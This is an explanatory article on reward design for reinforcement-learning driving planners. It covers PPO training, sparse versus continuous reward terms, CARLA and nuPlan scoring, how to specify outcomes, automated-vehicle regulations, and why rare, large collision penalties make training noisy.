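# Sparse and continuous reward terms for reinforcement-learning driving planners

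## How a driving planner learns from rewards

A self-driving car runs several programs. Perception software finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians around the car. The planner uses this information to choose the car's path and speed, and a controller converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. The division of work between these programs varies from system to system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes learned planners that output a maneuver such as a lane change, others that output a trajectory, and others that set the steering angle and acceleration directly.

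Engineers long wrote planners by hand. They defined a cost for every candidate trajectory, and the program searched for the one with the lowest cost. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) points out that this approach takes a lot of tuning before the car drives like a person. In imitation learning, a neural network instead learns to copy recordings of human drivers. Its main weakness is compounding error, in which a small deviation puts the car in a situation outside the recordings, where the next deviation is likely to be larger.

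In reinforcement learning, a planner learns by trial and error. It drives, a formula written by the designers scores what happens, and a training algorithm changes the planner to raise that score, called the reward. Nobody tells the planner which action was right, so everything the designers want from the planner has to be in the formula or follow from it.

### Observation, action, reward

At each short time step of training, the planner receives an observation and picks an action, and the simulator returns a reward and the next observation. In PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator whose version 2.0 appeared in December 2025, a step lasts 0.1 seconds. With the simpler of its two vehicle models, the observation is a list of 1,848 numbers: seven for the car and its goal, 217 for nearby road users and 1,624 for pieces of road. The planner chooses from 91 actions, each combining one of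 seven accelerations with one of thirteen steering values.

The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, and it is nearly always a neural network. During training, it usually assigns a probability to each action, and the program picks one at random using those probabilities. The car will therefore sometimes pull out and sometimes wait at the same junction in the same traffic. This variation allows the policy to find better behavior than its current behavior.

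An episode is one drive from a starting position to some end, such as arrival, a crash or a time limit. Adding up the rewards of an episode of $T$ steps gives its return:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses this plain sum, and "return" below means the same. The goal of learning is the highest average return over many episodes. If a policy usually does well but occasionally crashes, its value is the average of the returns from both outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs.

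Most training algorithms maximize a discounted sum of rewards. They multiply a reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and about 0.22 at 150 steps. Discounting therefore gives the planner some incentive to earn rewards sooner, even if the reward function doesn't include one. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) relies on this incentive, since its reward function rewards covering the route but has no term for covering it sooner.

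### Simulators and the driving score

A planner that learns by trial and error needs a simulator, where its errors are harmless. CARLA is an open-source, photorealistic simulator with towns, weather, traffic and simulated cameras. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use it. nuPlan starts its scenes from 1,282 hours of real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or react to the planner by a simple car-following rule. PufferDrive represents traffic as objects and road segments instead of photorealistic images, which lets a single graphics processor train policies at 300,000 steps per second, or more than eight hours of driving for each second of computing.

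Simulator speed limits which experiments are practical. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, put PufferDrive's step rate at roughly 9,000 times nuPlan's, and Jaeger and colleagues found that CARLA's leaderboard software can take up to a minute to reset between drives. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) accordingly treats photorealistic simulators as less suitable for large-scale reinforcement learning. The fast simulators are less detailed, which limits what a reward can cover. For example, traffic lights were still planned for PufferDrive 3.0 when version 2.0 came out, so a reward in version 2.0 could not penalize running a red light.

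CARLA also runs a public leaderboard, which ranks planners by their driving score. The score for each route is the percentage of the route the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the factor by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.70 for each red light the car runs. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

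Entrants noticed that this formula rewards giving up. Take a planner that hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route. If it drives to the end it scores 100 × 0.6⁵, about 8, whereas if it stops after two fifths it scores 40 × 0.6², about 14. CARLA changed the rules in March 2025 for exactly this reason. The formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* divides by a sum:

$$\text{penalty factor} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

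Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. The same planner now scores about 17 if it stops after two fifths of the route and about 22 if it finishes. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and Jaeger and colleagues report their CARLA results using the older one.

The driving score measures how well a finished planner drives, while the reward is used to train one, but both are formulas that will be optimized. People found the loophole in the leaderboard's driving score, and the training algorithm can likewise find one in the reward.

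nuPlan's score has a similar shape. As Karnchanachari and colleagues define it, checks such as "no at-fault collision" multiply a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2.

### An unprotected left turn

A small example makes it possible to work out returns by hand. A car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, and has no green arrow to hold that traffic back. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. The planner has to find a gap and use it. The episode lasts at most 20 seconds, or 200 steps of 0.1 seconds, and ends early if the car completes the turn or collides. The reward has four terms:

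- Completing the turn pays 1.
- A collision costs C, an amount the designer still has to choose.
- Each step pays 0.01 times the car's speed divided by the speed limit.
- Each step with an acceleration above 3 m/s² costs 0.01.

Three drives, none of them with hard acceleration, serve as reference points.

| Drive | Speed term | Event | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the turn in 100 steps at half the limit | 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
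| Crashes after 50 steps at the limit | 50 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.5 | −C | 0.5 − C |
| Waits for all 200 steps | 0 | none | 0 |

The two moving cars get the same 0.5 from the speed term because fifty steps at the speed limit cover the same distance as a hundred steps at half the limit. Summed over an episode, a reward proportional to speed is proportional to distance travelled. A car that completes the same path within the 20 seconds therefore gets 1.5 whatever its speed, and only discounting makes the quicker turn worth more. Rough driving does lower the return, with twenty steps of hard acceleration reducing it from 1.5 to 1.3. The crash ranks below waiting only if C is greater than 0.5.

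### From returns to a better policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the training algorithm in most of the driving studies discussed below. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and Li and colleagues name PPO and Soft Actor-Critic as the two dominant algorithms in recent work on learned planning. PPO is model-free, meaning that it learns from experience without first building a model of how the traffic will respond. More than 80 percent of the CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed use model-free methods.

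PPO alternates between driving and updating the policy. Several copies of the current policy drive in parallel for a fixed number of steps and record each observation, action and reward. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return still to come from a given situation, and this prediction is called the situation's value. An action's advantage is the difference between the return that followed it and the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.9 for a car at the stop line, then, ignoring discounting, a drive that completes the turn and returns 1.5 is 0.6 above the prediction, and a drive that waits to the end and returns 0 is 0.9 below it. The update makes the first drive's actions more probable and the second drive's actions less probable.

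The actual calculation goes step by step. For each step PPO computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's value for the situation at step $t$. If the car pulls out in front of a close oncoming vehicle and the value drops from 0.9 to −0.5, then $\delta_t$ is about −1.4, although nothing has hit anything yet. The advantage of an action adds up the $\delta$ of its own step and of the steps after it, with weights that shrink over time. A charge that falls on a single step can in this way lower the probability of a decision several seconds earlier. It works better once the critic has seen enough crashes to predict them.

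PPO then makes several passes over the same batch of driving before throwing it away. That saves simulation, but it carries a risk, since the advantages describe the old policy and become less valid as the policy moves away from it. Schulman and colleagues therefore limit how much a batch can change. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A_t$ its advantage. For each step PPO maximizes

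$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, take an action that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12 and no further. If the advantage is negative, the gain from lowering the probability ends at 0.08. The minimum keeps the full penalty in place for changes in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

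A planner's performance depends on its training settings as well as its reward, so a bad planner is only weak evidence of a bad reward. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an earlier CARLA planner, with the same reward under two groups of settings: its original PPO settings and settings common for Atari games. The original settings make 960 small updates per batch, while the Atari settings make 16 updates at an initial learning rate 25 times as high. With the Atari settings, the average driving score rose from 22 to 33, though scores varied widely between training runs in both cases, and training time fell from 32 hours to 22.

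### Sparse and continuous terms

A sparse term is zero at almost every step and pays or charges when a defined event happens. In the left turn, the 1 for completing and the C for colliding are sparse. A continuous term gives a graded value at every step, as the speed term does. The default reward in PufferDrive mixes both kinds: −1 for a collision, −1 for leaving the road, +1 for reaching the goal, and at every step a deduction of 0.0002 times the change in speed per second. (The documentation calls this last term a jerk penalty, though the formula is that of an acceleration.)

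The labels "sparse" and "continuous" work for clear cases, but they tend to conflate three separate properties of a reward term: how often it is nonzero, whether its value is all-or-nothing or graded, and whether it measures an outcome or gives guidance. An outcome term measures something people want for its own sake, such as arriving, not colliding or having a comfortable ride. A guidance term rewards a way of driving that the designer expects to lead to good outcomes. Researchers call adding guidance terms reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found examples such as rewarding the planner for staying near the center of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles and not changing lanes. Guidance can conflict with the outcome it is meant to promote. They note that a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving over to give room to a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably.

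Sparse and continuous reward terms can each represent an outcome or provide guidance. A penalty on acceleration is continuous because it applies at every step and has a graded value, but it represents an outcome, since passenger comfort is one of the goals of a drive. The lane-change penalty is sparse but provides guidance.

| Term | Nonzero | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge for a collision | rarely | all-or-nothing | outcome |
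| Collision charge that grows with impact speed | rarely | graded | outcome |
| Comfort penalty proportional to acceleration | at most steps | graded | outcome |
| 0.01 for each step above 3 m/s² | during hard acceleration | all-or-nothing | outcome |
| Penalty for changing lanes | rarely | all-or-nothing | guidance |
| Reward for closeness to the lane center | at nearly every step | graded | guidance |

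Published scores also mix different kinds of terms. Distelzweig and colleagues multiply three "outcome" indicators (no at-fault collision, no leaving the road, goal reached) by a "behavior" score that combines comfort, lane alignment and lane centering. The real difference between the two groups is that the first is all-or-nothing and the second is graded. The behavior score therefore groups comfort, which passengers feel, with lane centering, which they may never notice.

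Some terms are hard to classify. The penalty for exceeding 3 m/s² is all-or-nothing at each step, but its total grows with the number of steps over the limit, so over a whole episode it acts much like a continuous term. The speed term is even harder to classify. It rewards distance, and progress toward the destination is an outcome, but speed itself is at best a means. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between outcome and guidance is not always clear when nobody has written down the true objective, as is usual in driving.

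How rare an event is also depends on the driving policy. At the start of training, a policy may crash in most episodes and complete almost no turns, so the collision penalty is common and the completion reward is rare. Training reverses this. After two to three billion steps in two of CARLA's towns, agents in PufferDrive reach more than 95 percent of their goals, and their combined rate of collisions and leaving the road is about 3 percent per 30-second episode.

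## Stating what the planner must achieve

The reward for the left turn subtracts C for a collision and adds 1 for completing the turn, but both events still need definitions, because a simulator can only score events that a program can detect. Before choosing any weights, the designer has to decide, for example, whether a scraped mirror counts as a collision and whether a car that stops with its rear end still in the oncoming lane has completed the turn.

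The designer starts with a list of outcomes. Knox and colleagues suggest progress to the destination, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They add that the right list depends on whose interests count. A taxi company and a cyclist in the next lane would weigh the outcomes differently, and so might people in different countries. For each outcome, the designer then has to choose an event or quantity to measure, set any threshold, and decide whether the outcome is a limit or a preference.

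The planner should not violate a limit, whatever it would gain, but it can satisfy a preference to varying degrees and may give up some of it to get more of something else. The distinction is not entirely clean, because no planner has a crash probability of exactly zero. In practice, a limit on collisions is a maximum acceptable rate that someone has to choose.

For the left turn the list might look like this, with thresholds that are only illustrative:

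| Outcome | Event or quantity | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact with a road user or object, and the speed at impact | Any contact | Limit |
| Leaving the road | Part of the car beyond the road edge | Any wheel | Limit |
| Completion | Whole car in the exit lane | Within 20 seconds | Preference |
| Traffic rules | Speed, and braking forced on oncoming cars | Posted limit, 2 m/s² of braking | Limit, with exceptions |
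| Comfort | Acceleration | 3 m/s² | Preference |

### Measuring the five outcomes

Collisions are the easiest to detect. In the CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues surveyed, a collision is an overlap between the car's bounding box, a simple block that represents its shape, and any other object. Recording only whether a collision happened treats a touch at walking pace the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize many published safety terms for this. Some papers measure damage instead, but damage is extremely hard to calculate outside a simulator, so the review favors using the car's speed at impact. A score such as nuPlan's, which counts only at-fault collisions, also needs a rule to exclude cases where, for example, another driver runs into a car that is waiting correctly at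 the stop line.

Papers measure leaving the road differently. Delavari and colleagues give 2 to 3 meters from the lane center or intended path as a typical tolerance. For one CARLA planner in the Knox review, the car counted as having "left the lane" once its center was more than 2 meters from the route. If the lane is 4 meters wide and the car 1.8, the car's side crosses the line at an offset of 1.1 meters, and at 2 meters half the car is in the next lane. A 2-meter threshold therefore catches lane departures late, and it is the wrong test for leaving the road, since a car passing a parked van can be 2 meters off its route and still on the asphalt. The paper that introduced CARLA measured the share of the car overlapping the sidewalk or the opposite lane, which is closer to what people object to.

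A completion requirement must specify a destination and usually a time limit. The fraction of the route covered is a natural measure for partial credit, but Knox and colleagues found a flaw in it. A car that always stops exactly halfway and a car that finishes half its trips but never starts the rest both average 0.5, yet the researchers would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway. Time limits can also count correct driving as failure. Some papers allow 8 seconds to cross an intersection, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most such limits exist to keep training practical. In the left turn, a planner that waits 20 seconds because no gap opens has driven correctly, even though it has not completed the turn. "Complete the turn once there is a safe gap" would be a better requirement, but then a program has to recognize a safe gap.

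Traffic rules range from easy to very hard to check. A program can check a speed limit at every step, but yielding depends on what the other driver had to do. For yielding, the table uses the braking that the turning car forces on oncoming traffic, and the designer still has to choose how much braking is too much. Knox and colleagues considered measuring violations by their legal penalties, but fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit. None of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed enforced the speed limit strictly. These rewards penalized larger violations more, which in effect turns the limit into a preference. The reviewers also found no mechanism for relaxing a rule, for example to cross a lane marking around an obstacle.

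Comfort is hard to measure well. The prevailing industry standard evaluates vibrations that reach the passenger's spine, and its results depend on the passenger's age and height and the length of exposure. Abouelazm and colleagues consider that impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing. Reward designers instead use acceleration, steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which miss some of what passengers feel. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is briefly afraid because the driver brakes later than the passenger would like, even though the driver saw the obstacle all along. A survey after the ride might catch this, but people report their experiences unreliably. Whether they use the service again may be better evidence. Comfort has to remain a preference rather than a requirement, because braking hard is right when a child runs into the road.

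### What the rules for automated vehicles require

The newest regulations contain few thresholds for a designer to use. In June 2026 a UN forum approved two regulations, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The Global Technical Regulation is not directly binding, because each country decides through its own process whether to adopt it. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals, and it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

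Both regulations require the manufacturer to demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must also avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects and comply with traffic laws. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes the draft global regulation's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers make their argument in a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) confirms that the rules rely more on the safety case, and on monitoring cars in service, than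 on pass-or-fail tests.

A count of collisions doesn't show which ones the automated car caused. During the negotiations, one proposal was to remove "collision" from the examples of a system failing its requirements, on the grounds that the car does not cause some collisions and cannot avoid others, such as when a person suddenly appears in its path (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*). SAE, an engineering body, proposed requiring a root-cause analysis when a collision during the manufacturer's testing involves the automated system (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A simulator can log every contact, but it can't do that analysis unless somebody programs a definition of fault.

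| Requirement | What a program can count | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Do not cause a collision | Contacts and impact speeds | Who or what caused them |
| Reduce the severity of a collision that the car cannot avoid | Speed lost before impact | Whether the car could have avoided it |
| Obey traffic law | Red lights run, speed above the limit | Proper yielding, justified exceptions |
| Respond to relevant objects | Objects the car failed to respond to | Which objects are relevant |
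| Match a competent and careful driver | Collisions per kilometer | What such a driver would have done |

An older and narrower UN rule covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. Its original text, in the copy from MarkLines, capped the speed at 60 km/h. A program can check this cap at every step, but a cap is much harder to write for a city junction, where the right speed depends on who is about to cross.

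The European Union already has binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). Under a later amendment (European Commission, 2026), authorities still assess each system against technical specifications in the regulation's annexes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same standard as the UN, that of a careful and competent human driver. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

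Sidley found no US federal regulation of automated driving systems as of March 2026. NHTSA, the American regulator, asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), partly to inform possible domestic rules. Ordinary US vehicle standards must be specific and objective, so a safety case would be a considerable change. California has required companies to report countable events, including collisions and disengagements (when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over). Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver causes more disengagements and may prevent some collisions, so either count alone can mislead.

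Abouelazm and colleagues found that neither of two industry standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), defines safety in a way that a designer could use in a reward. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and SOTIF covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. The designer has to replace "did not cause a collision" with something countable, such as contacts while the car was moving without right of way. The designer can't tell from the reward whether the trained planner meets the original requirement.

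### How researchers wrote their rewards

Many researchers skipped the list and began with the reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Their review, published in 2021 with a journal version in 2023, therefore describes an earlier generation of planners. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the entire reward, mostly by writing to the authors. They also developed eight checks for rewards. Five concern the reward's terms and how its designers arrived at and reported them. The other three, such as whether a crash earns more than staying parked, depend on how the car behaves over a drive.

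Designers should check each term of the reward for guidance. Where they find it, they should either use a method with a proven guarantee or have a persuasive argument that the term does no harm. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly contained guidance, and two more arguably did. One rewarded overtaking, another penalized any steering away from straight ahead, and a third penalized having the turn signal on. Eight of the ten papers studied closely were among the thirteen. None of those eight separated its guidance from the reward for outcomes, and only one discussed the harm this could do. That paper, on a car trained in a racing game, reported that the car missed the best line partly because the reward kept it near the middle of the track.

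Outcomes can also conflict with each other. Rewarding fuel savings discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that a trade between two correctly weighted outcomes can still make the drive better overall, whereas a planner can collect more guidance reward while the drive gets worse. They recommend writing the outcome and guidance terms separately and reporting the total for each. In their view, failing this check reveals a problem in the reward, while failing any of the next four is only a warning.

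A missing attribute is an outcome that the reward leaves out, so the planner has no direct incentive to account for it. In one highway paper in the review, the reward was 1 per step, minus a penalty for deviating from the desired speed and 0.01 for each lane change, with no term for collisions. That may be acceptable if another component prevents crashes, but then the designers should say so. Comfort is a more common omission, and Abouelazm and colleagues count nine papers whose rewards leave it out.

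The opposite mistake is to include redundant attributes. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repairs, the reward counts the same dent twice. Deleting either term would leave something out, because only the collision term covers injuries and only the repair term covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair term already covers it.

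The check for trial-and-error design concerns how designers chose the numbers in the reward. Eight author groups described their process, and all eight had written a weighted sum, trained a planner, watched it drive and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This can fit the reward to one algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. It also makes later comparisons unfair, since the algorithm used during tuning has an advantage. Knox and colleagues accept two exceptions. Designers may tune guidance that they keep separate, and they may correct the reward when watching the planner changes their understanding of what they want. Under the second exception, a designer who dislikes what the planner does can nearly always describe the next adjustment as a better understanding of the goal. A written list of requirements, dated before training, would at least show what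 changed.

Incomplete reporting is the easiest problem to fix. Only one of the ten papers fully reported its reward, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and step length. For another, even the first author did not know how much simulated time a step covered. These details change what the reward means. Over 20 seconds, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 20 if steps last 0.1 seconds, but to 5 if they last 0.4 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away is multiplied by 0.37 with the shorter steps and 0.78 with the longer ones.

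The later surveys sort terms by subject. Abouelazm and colleagues use safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and set aside terms that exist only to help training. Delavari and colleagues list 16 types of reward in the CARLA literature: eleven continuous, four sparse and one that can be either. Collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane center are among the most common, so guidance of the kind that Knox and colleagues criticized was still in use in 2025. Sorting by subject can hide such guidance, as when Delavari and colleagues put lane-center deviation under safety, next to collisions.

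Knox and colleagues count rewards for distance to other vehicles as guidance, but Abouelazm and colleagues want every safety reward to include a continuous measure of risk, such as time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Which view is right probably depends on how close the vehicles are. A near miss that frightens a passenger or makes another driver brake is a bad outcome even without contact. On an open road, people in either car are unlikely to notice whether the gap is 60 meters or 80.

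## Rewarding collisions and completed maneuvers

The left-turn reward contains two clear events, the collision and the completed turn. Designers can score such events in several ways, and the choice changes what the planner learns even when the events are defined the same way.

### Forms of penalty and bonus

The simplest collision term subtracts a fixed amount for each collision. Abouelazm and colleagues found this term in a dozen papers and consider its value hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. For example, a penalty of 10 far outweighs a completion bonus of 1 but barely reduces a bonus of 1,000.

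Other designers charge more for faster crashes. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia use −C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in meters per second. One formula in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues grows with the square of the speed, as −C(v² + 0.5). With C set to 1, the penalties are:

| Car's speed at impact | Fixed | −(1 + 0.1v) | −(v² + 0.5) |
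|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | −1 | −1.5 | −25.5 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | −1 | −2 | −100.5 |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | −1 | −2.4 | −196.5 |

Under the fixed penalty, braking doesn't improve a planner's reward once a collision is unavoidable. Slowing from 14 to 10 m/s before impact cuts the Tartu penalty by a sixth and the squared one by about half. The squared penalty is more realistic because the car's kinetic energy also falls by about half. But both formulas use only the car's own speed, which works poorly for the left turn. If a car creeps across at 5 m/s and an oncoming vehicle hits it at 14 m/s, the penalty is that of a 5 m/s crash. The vehicles' relative speed would be a better measure.

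Two papers in the review vary the penalty by what the car hits, with different amounts for different kinds of road user or obstacle.

Designers can also end the episode at the collision, so that the car loses every reward it could still have earned. In the Tartu study, this loss can exceed the collision penalty. Each car has up to eight waypoints and earns 0.25 for each one it reaches, so a crash before the first waypoint forfeits as much as 2. The penalty for a crash at walking pace is little more than C, which is at most 1. The researchers draw C at random for each car and end its drive after a collision with another vehicle only if C is at least 0.5. A car with a smaller C receives the penalty and drives on. In the left turn, a car that could drive on after clipping an oncoming vehicle would still collect the reward of 1 for completing the turn.

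The basic bonus is a single reward for reaching the goal. One planner that Abouelazm and colleagues describe also receives rewards at 40 and 60 percent of the way. The Tartu waypoints provide more frequent rewards, since they lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. Three papers reward overtaking, which is a form of guidance. A planner could drop back and overtake the same vehicle again for another reward, unless the designer rewards overtaking only once per vehicle.

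### What event terms leave open

A designer who rewards the completed turn doesn't have to decide how long a gap the car needs or how hard it should accelerate into it. The planner can work that out from the traffic and its own car's abilities. The reward in the Tartu study includes continuous terms for staying near the lane center and aligned with the road, but no terms for choosing the correct lane before a turn or giving way to pedestrians. The researchers built 128 scenarios in which the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, and the trained planner changed lanes before turning in 127 of them. It did less well with pedestrians. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 percent of scenarios, and when the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15 percent.

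Event terms are also easy to check after a drive. A program can find each contact between vehicles in a recording and recompute the penalty, whichever planner was driving.

Fault is harder to establish, even in a simulator. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained planners at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. In their simulator, the other road users replay their recorded movements and can't react. Of the 40 failures they classified for their own planner, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. A reward term that penalizes every contact would have penalized the planner for those collisions too.

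### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Suppose the left-turn reward depends only on collisions and completed turns, and an untrained policy completes the turn once in 10,000 drives. A batch of 1,000 drives then has a 90 percent chance of containing no completed turn, in which case nothing in the batch makes turning more probable. The batch probably contains collisions, and the easiest way to avoid those is to stay still. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports this outcome for an agent with all-or-nothing penalties. The agent's collision rate during training was low, at 0.083, because it hardly moved.

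Overtaking is harder to discover by chance than a turn, because the car has to pull out, pass and return before it gets any reward. In *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), an agent with only a sparse reward never overtook. The researchers also tried hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the car ended up, but success was very low and safety was poor. On unseen routes, the only sparse-reward agent that did a substantial amount of overtaking had learned from a model trained with continuous reward terms.

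A batch made up almost entirely of failures can also damage a policy that already drives reasonably. Penalizing a failure makes the actions that led to it less likely but provides no information about which action should replace them, so the probabilities drift toward uniform. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) reports that training became unstable and collapsed for this reason. It addressed the problem by adding replays of the recorded human drives, which supplied the missing successes.

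The penalty for a crash falls on one step, but the mistake may have come much earlier. If the car crashes at step 50 of the left turn, the decision to pull out at step 20 may have caused it, and the hard braking at step 45 may have been right. The most basic training algorithms make all 50 actions less probable, including the braking. PPO's critic can help identify which actions were responsible, but it also needs crashes to learn from. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that much of a drive that ends in a crash may carry no information about safety, because nothing dangerous was happening yet.

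Abouelazm and colleagues object that a collision penalty scores near misses the same as safe drives. A car that clears the oncoming traffic by half a meter gets the same reward of 1.5 as one that clears it by 20 meters. A planner that keeps leaving half a meter will eventually misjudge a gap and crash, which lowers its average return over many drives, but the training algorithm can detect the difference only after those crashes.

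Discounting also shifts the balance between the penalty and the bonus. With γ = 0.99, at the moment the car pulls out, a crash 50 steps later counts for 0.61 C and a completion 100 steps later counts for 0.37. The crash therefore weighs about 65 percent more relative to the bonus than it would without discounting, even though C is unchanged. With the discount factor of 0.92 that Lu and colleagues used, an event 50 steps away keeps only 1.5 percent of its value. Their planner could work with such heavy discounting partly because it also learned from human driving. A planner that learned only from a collision penalty would get almost no signal to avoid a risky decision several seconds before the impact.

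### The variance of a rare penalty

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed that a rare, large penalty causes problems even with a correct reward and plenty of data.

Their argument starts from how a training algorithm decides which way to change the policy. Let θ stand for the parameters of the network and π(a | s) for the probability that it chooses action a in situation s. One drive with return R gives the estimate

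$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving θ in the direction of the sum makes the actions of this drive more probable. The size of R determines how far θ moves, and its sign determines whether θ moves in that direction or the opposite one. Averaged over infinitely many drives, the estimate points exactly in the direction that raises the average return. A real batch is finite, so its estimate is noisy, and the noise depends on how much R varies between drives.

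Let p be the probability of a crash and C the penalty. Crashes lower the average return by about pC. If pC is small compared with what a planner gains by completing more maneuvers, a reckless planner gets a higher average return than a careful one. To hold the crash probability down to p, the designer must therefore set C much larger than 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of one accident in a billion drives, which requires a penalty of well over a billion.

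Suppose the return is −C after a crash and somewhere between −1 and 1 otherwise. The variance is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Crashes alone contribute pC² to the first part, and the average of R can't be further from zero than pC + (1 − p). Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \;\ge\; pC^2 - \big(pC + 1 - p\big)^2 \;\approx\; pC^2$$

when C is at least 1/p and p is small. The penalty enters squared and the probability does not, so making crashes rarer and raising C in proportion makes the variance grow.

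In the left turn, a car that goes gets 1.5 if it completes the turn and 0.5 − C if it crashes. The two returns differ by C + 1, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(C+1)$$

With a crash probability of one in a million per drive and a crash penalty C of 1.5 million, the standard deviation of the return is about 1,500, while a good drive earns 1.5. The average return is almost exactly 0, the same as for waiting, but the average over a batch of 10,000 drives is almost never near 0. There is a 99 percent chance that the batch contains no crash, and then the average is 1.5 and the planner looks perfect. If the batch contains one crash, the average is about −148.

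The next table repeats the calculation for other crash probabilities, each time using the C that makes going and waiting equally good. The last column gives the number of drives needed to estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.15, a tenth of the reward for a good drive.

| Crash probability | C | Standard deviation | Drives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 150 | 15 | 10,000 |
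| 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 150 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 million | 1,500 | 100 million |

PufferDrive runs 300,000 steps per second, so simulating 100 million turns of 100 steps each takes more than nine hours. This produces an estimate of one number for one policy, before the training algorithm has updated that policy.

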